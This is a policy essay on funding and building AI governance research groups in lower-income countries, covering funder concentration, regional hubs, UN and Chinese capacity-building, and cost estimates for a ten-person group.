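Foreign funding may shift a country's research toward the funder's priorities. If a country has a dozen people qualified to study AI policy and a foreign foundation hires four of them to work on engineered pandemics, fewer remain to examine the welfare system. Foreign funding does less damage if it is used to train new people instead of hiring away existing ones.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) recommends supporting universities, unions, journalists, digital rights groups and affected communities so they can help define responsible AI for their own societies. It adds that such groups can't replace the state in holding AI's users to account. Abungu and colleagues call catastrophic risk one of several important concerns, and don't ask anyone to drop local problems.

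The objection is strongest against grants for a topic the funder has chosen. It is weaker against core support, such as the Ford Foundation's funding for Strathmore's law centre, because the group decides how to use the money. Funders who want research on catastrophic risk could also pay for work on a local priority at the same institution.

### Blind spots, funders and the value of clustering

People who trained together and share a funder are likely to overlook the same things. *Global AI Governance Must Start With Global AI Knowledge Creation*, an Envoy article by a UN development analyst and two co-authors, makes this argument about research as a whole. American and European researchers mostly work with one another. The article argues that if their regions set the research agenda, the resulting rules will reflect an equally narrow set of views. This is plausible but hard to prove, as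 Shrestha and colleagues acknowledged about research on AI bias.

The danger of relying on a few funders is easier to show. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems slipping out of human control, warns that foundations can withdraw money faster than elections change governments. Governments can withdraw it just as abruptly. Okolo reports that many, if not all, of USAID's digital programmes lost their funding when the United States closed the aid agency. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *Codeveloping the Model*, the United States also cut a digital policy project in the Philippines and a joint programme with Singapore that had trained Southeast Asian officials since 2012.

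Starting groups in ten countries doesn't reduce this risk if the same donor pays for all ten. The European AI & Society Fund is a better model. It pools money from 17 funders, so if one leaves, the others can keep the grantees going. In 2025 it supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries, according to its annual report. Its open calls also give unknown applicants a chance. The fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports a record 325 proposals and €2.4 million in new grants, less than a quarter of what GovAI spent that year.

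The strongest argument for leaving the field where it is is that researchers benefit from working near one another. Those who meet every day catch one another's mistakes and hear about new work before publication, advantages that a lone researcher in a distant capital doesn't have. The Future of Humanity Institute owed much of its success to its researchers sharing a room, and GovAI offers its founders a "high-context environment" where they can test their ideas on people who know the field.

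That is a good reason not to spread a hundred researchers across a hundred countries, but it supports building a few more clusters. Okolo and Raji propose regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, with enough local expertise that researchers could keep international connections without moving abroad. The first ten researchers in Jakarta would probably add more than another ten in London. Cape Town already has several groups near one another.

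### Whether agreements last longer

Adan argues that AI capabilities spread as they become cheaper, so most agreements will eventually need the cooperation of many countries. A country that helped write an agreement is more likely to trust it and keep to it. Leaving countries out early can also lock in terms that they will later refuse, or push them towards a rival coalition led by China.

Adan cites the failures of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which rich countries negotiated largely among themselves. But opposition within rich countries was a major cause of both failures. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting treaty in 2012.

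The minimum corporate tax, which Adan cites as a deal that spread successfully from a small group, is better evidence for including more countries. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka declined to join the 2021 agreement. In 2023, African governments led a successful vote in the General Assembly to start work on a UN tax convention.

Taking part in negotiations may not lead countries to commit to a treaty. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, but by July 2025 no country from what Okolo and Raji call the Global Majority had signed it. Ten months is, however, a short time for a treaty.

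Experts could tell a delegation what burdens a clause would impose and later check whether other parties comply. Even with a seat in the negotiations, a government without such experts has to trust another country's word. The argument is reasonable, but it rests more on common sense than on evidence that agreements last longer when the parties are well advised.

Small groups agree faster, and Adan accepts that rich countries and great powers will sometimes need to meet alone. Urgent rules on testing frontier models are one example, because few governments could carry them out. The case for a small group is much weaker for rules that every country must enforce, such as limits on publishing biological tools. Gruver-Barr and LaForge noted in *Minding the AI Power Gap* (2023) that most discussion of AI's effects was taking place in countries that together had 1.3 billion people, while 6.7 billion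 lived in low- and middle-income countries.

### Finding people and keeping them

Trained people often leave. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and large companies in rich countries can outbid almost any local employer. That figure covers technical researchers from all countries, but a policy specialist in Lagos faces similar temptations. A funder might reasonably worry that the people it pays to train will leave for jobs in cities like London.

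There are plenty of beginners, however, since both GovAI and the Global Center on AI Governance turn away most of their applicants. Most countries lack paid jobs for beginners after their training, and senior researchers to supervise them. Emigration is therefore a reason to fund jobs at home as well as training. The objection still holds for the first few years, because directors need experience running a research team, and that takes time to gain.

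### Ways to build a group

| Method | What it supplies | Who sets the agenda | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship abroad, then return | Training and contacts | The host, then the fellow's employer | Fellows may not go home |
| Branch of an existing group | A known name, payroll and experienced managers | Headquarters | Headquarters can close it |
| Seed grant | A new, independent group | The founder, within the funder's interests | The money soon runs out |
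| Regional network | Shared tests and joint positions | The members | It adds few new staff |
| UN programme | Wide reach and access to ministries | Member states | It may avoid critics of governments |

Fellowships abroad are the easiest option because they already exist. GovAI accepts applicants from any country for its three-month fellowship in London. FindMyMoney.App's listing, *GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026 Applied Track*, gave the stipend as £12,000 plus travel support. The fellowship can teach someone the subject, but it doesn't provide a job afterwards in a city such as Accra. A funder could add a year's salary, payable only if the fellow works at an institution in their own country.

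Government placements are another way to bring people home. TechCongress, an American programme, puts technology experts in congressional offices. GovAI would like someone to start similar programmes in Britain, the EU institutions, Taiwan, South Korea and other "middle powers". This could also work in Kenya or Indonesia, and fellows placed in their own country's ministries would not face the citizenship rules that keep foreigners out of American and British government jobs.

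A new group that starts as a branch does not have to register a charity, set up payroll and win a reputation all at once. Carnegie India had its parent's name from the start, which probably helped it work with the foreign ministry. But a branch's parent still sets its budget and can change its mind. A funder who wants an independent institution could agree in advance on a date when the branch will get its own board.

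Seed grants suit founders who already know what they want to do. GovAI offers a salaried year, about $150,000 from partner funders, introductions to other donors and help finding an organisation to handle a non-profit's payroll and accounts. It can't sponsor visas, and it prefers founders to live somewhere that suits their project or close to its staff, who are mostly in London and Washington. Someone in Jakarta could therefore apply without moving if their project suited the city, but they would still need some background in AI governance, which is easier to get in London.

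Networks work best when they come with funding. The Belmont Forum, a partnership of research funders, has paid out hundreds of millions of euros since 2009 for environmental projects involving more than 1,000 scientists from 90 countries, according to Gruver-Barr and LaForge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* recommends forming coalitions around a shared need, such as computing power or training, instead of dividing countries into North and South. Kenya and Estonia, for example, might work together on a skills programme if both needed one.

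Governments can also build their own institutes. Encode Justice (2025), a youth advocacy group, asked rich countries to help the Global South create AI safety institutes, starting with a feasibility study within six months. Singapore used an existing university centre, an approach that would be easier to copy than Britain's much more expensive one.

### The United Nations and its rivals

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. The resolution is a recommendation and doesn't create a budget. China has followed up with an action plan, regular diplomatic meetings, and workshops in Shanghai and Beijing that drew participants from more than 40 countries. Okolo uses "capacity-building" for all of this, and also for training researchers, providing data centres and helping governments write rules.

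The main objection to China's version of capacity building is that it leaves out the rules. Participants in a workshop reported by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said that China treats Western-style governance as an obstacle to development and gives civil society little room. Okolo adds that infrastructure investment may come with systems that give government ministries the data and control, without independent audits. Even with these omissions, a Kenyan official could still learn something useful from training in Shanghai. Malaysia, for one, wants to work with both China and the United States.

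The American alternative is small. Okolo counts $15 million announced for AI capacity-building and another $33 million from a partnership that no longer operates. European and Canadian agencies have made longer commitments. The EU's Africa Initiative has €500.5 million for joint research with African institutions, though it covers many subjects besides AI. Okolo argues for more American spending partly because of competition with China, and a programme designed for that purpose could end when the rivalry changes.

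The UN could give groups steadier support. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, proposes an "AI Capacity and Access Framework" as one of six results the UN dialogue should reach over several years. Envoy's contributors want a research fund for projects led jointly by institutions from richer and poorer countries, with regional hubs reporting to the scientific panel each year.

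Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration* suggests, more concretely, that the dialogue should commission regional research and tests in particular languages and cite them alongside developers' work. This may be the most useful of the proposals, because it would give small research groups funding and an audience.

UN programmes have two weaknesses that more money wouldn't fix. Member states run them, so they are better at training officials than at supporting a group that takes its own government to court. Promises also tend to go unchecked. The declaration from India's AI summit, which was not a UN meeting, had the same problem. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* welcomed the declaration's attention to access and local innovation, but found no mechanism for tracking whether governments kept their voluntary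 commitments.

### What a ten-person group would cost

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, and McAleese estimated its staff at 40 full-time equivalents, which works out to about $300,000 a person. At that rate, a group of ten would cost about $3 million a year.

This figure is much too high for most countries. GovAI's spending also covered 81 fellows, who stayed about three months each and added roughly 20 person-years of work. Counting them lowers the cost to about $200,000 a person, or $2 million for ten. GovAI was also expanding quickly and preparing an office in Washington. Its costs reflect prices in two of the world's more expensive cities, and it gives typical salaries for its founders as £70,000 to £113,500 in London and $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington.

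Local salaries are harder to estimate. ILINA offered fellows $3,500 for about three months at 20 hours a week, equivalent to $28,000 for a full-time year. Those fellows were beginners, so $40,000 is a reasonable guess for the average salary in a Nairobi group that includes senior staff. The estimates below add 50% for an office, employer's costs, travel, events and accounting.

| Average salary | Ten salaries | Total yearly cost |
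|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $250,000 | $375,000 |
| $40,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| $90,000, about the bottom of GovAI's London range | $900,000 | $1.35 million |

The middle estimate, $600,000 a year for a group of ten, is a fifth of the figure based on GovAI's spending and about nine times the yearly core support that Strathmore's centre gets from the Ford Foundation. GovAI's $150,000 seed grant would fund such a group for three months, or pay for two people besides the founder for 15 months. Twenty such groups would cost $12 million a year, roughly what GovAI spent in 2025 and a little over 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

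Finding twenty directors would be harder than finding the $12 million. Each would have to do good research, raise money and get a meeting with a minister, and anyone who can do this could probably earn a London salary. A group can afford to match that salary for a few people. Two senior staff at $90,000 and eight others at $30,000 would bring the group's total cost to $630,000, only $30,000 more than if all ten earned $40,000.
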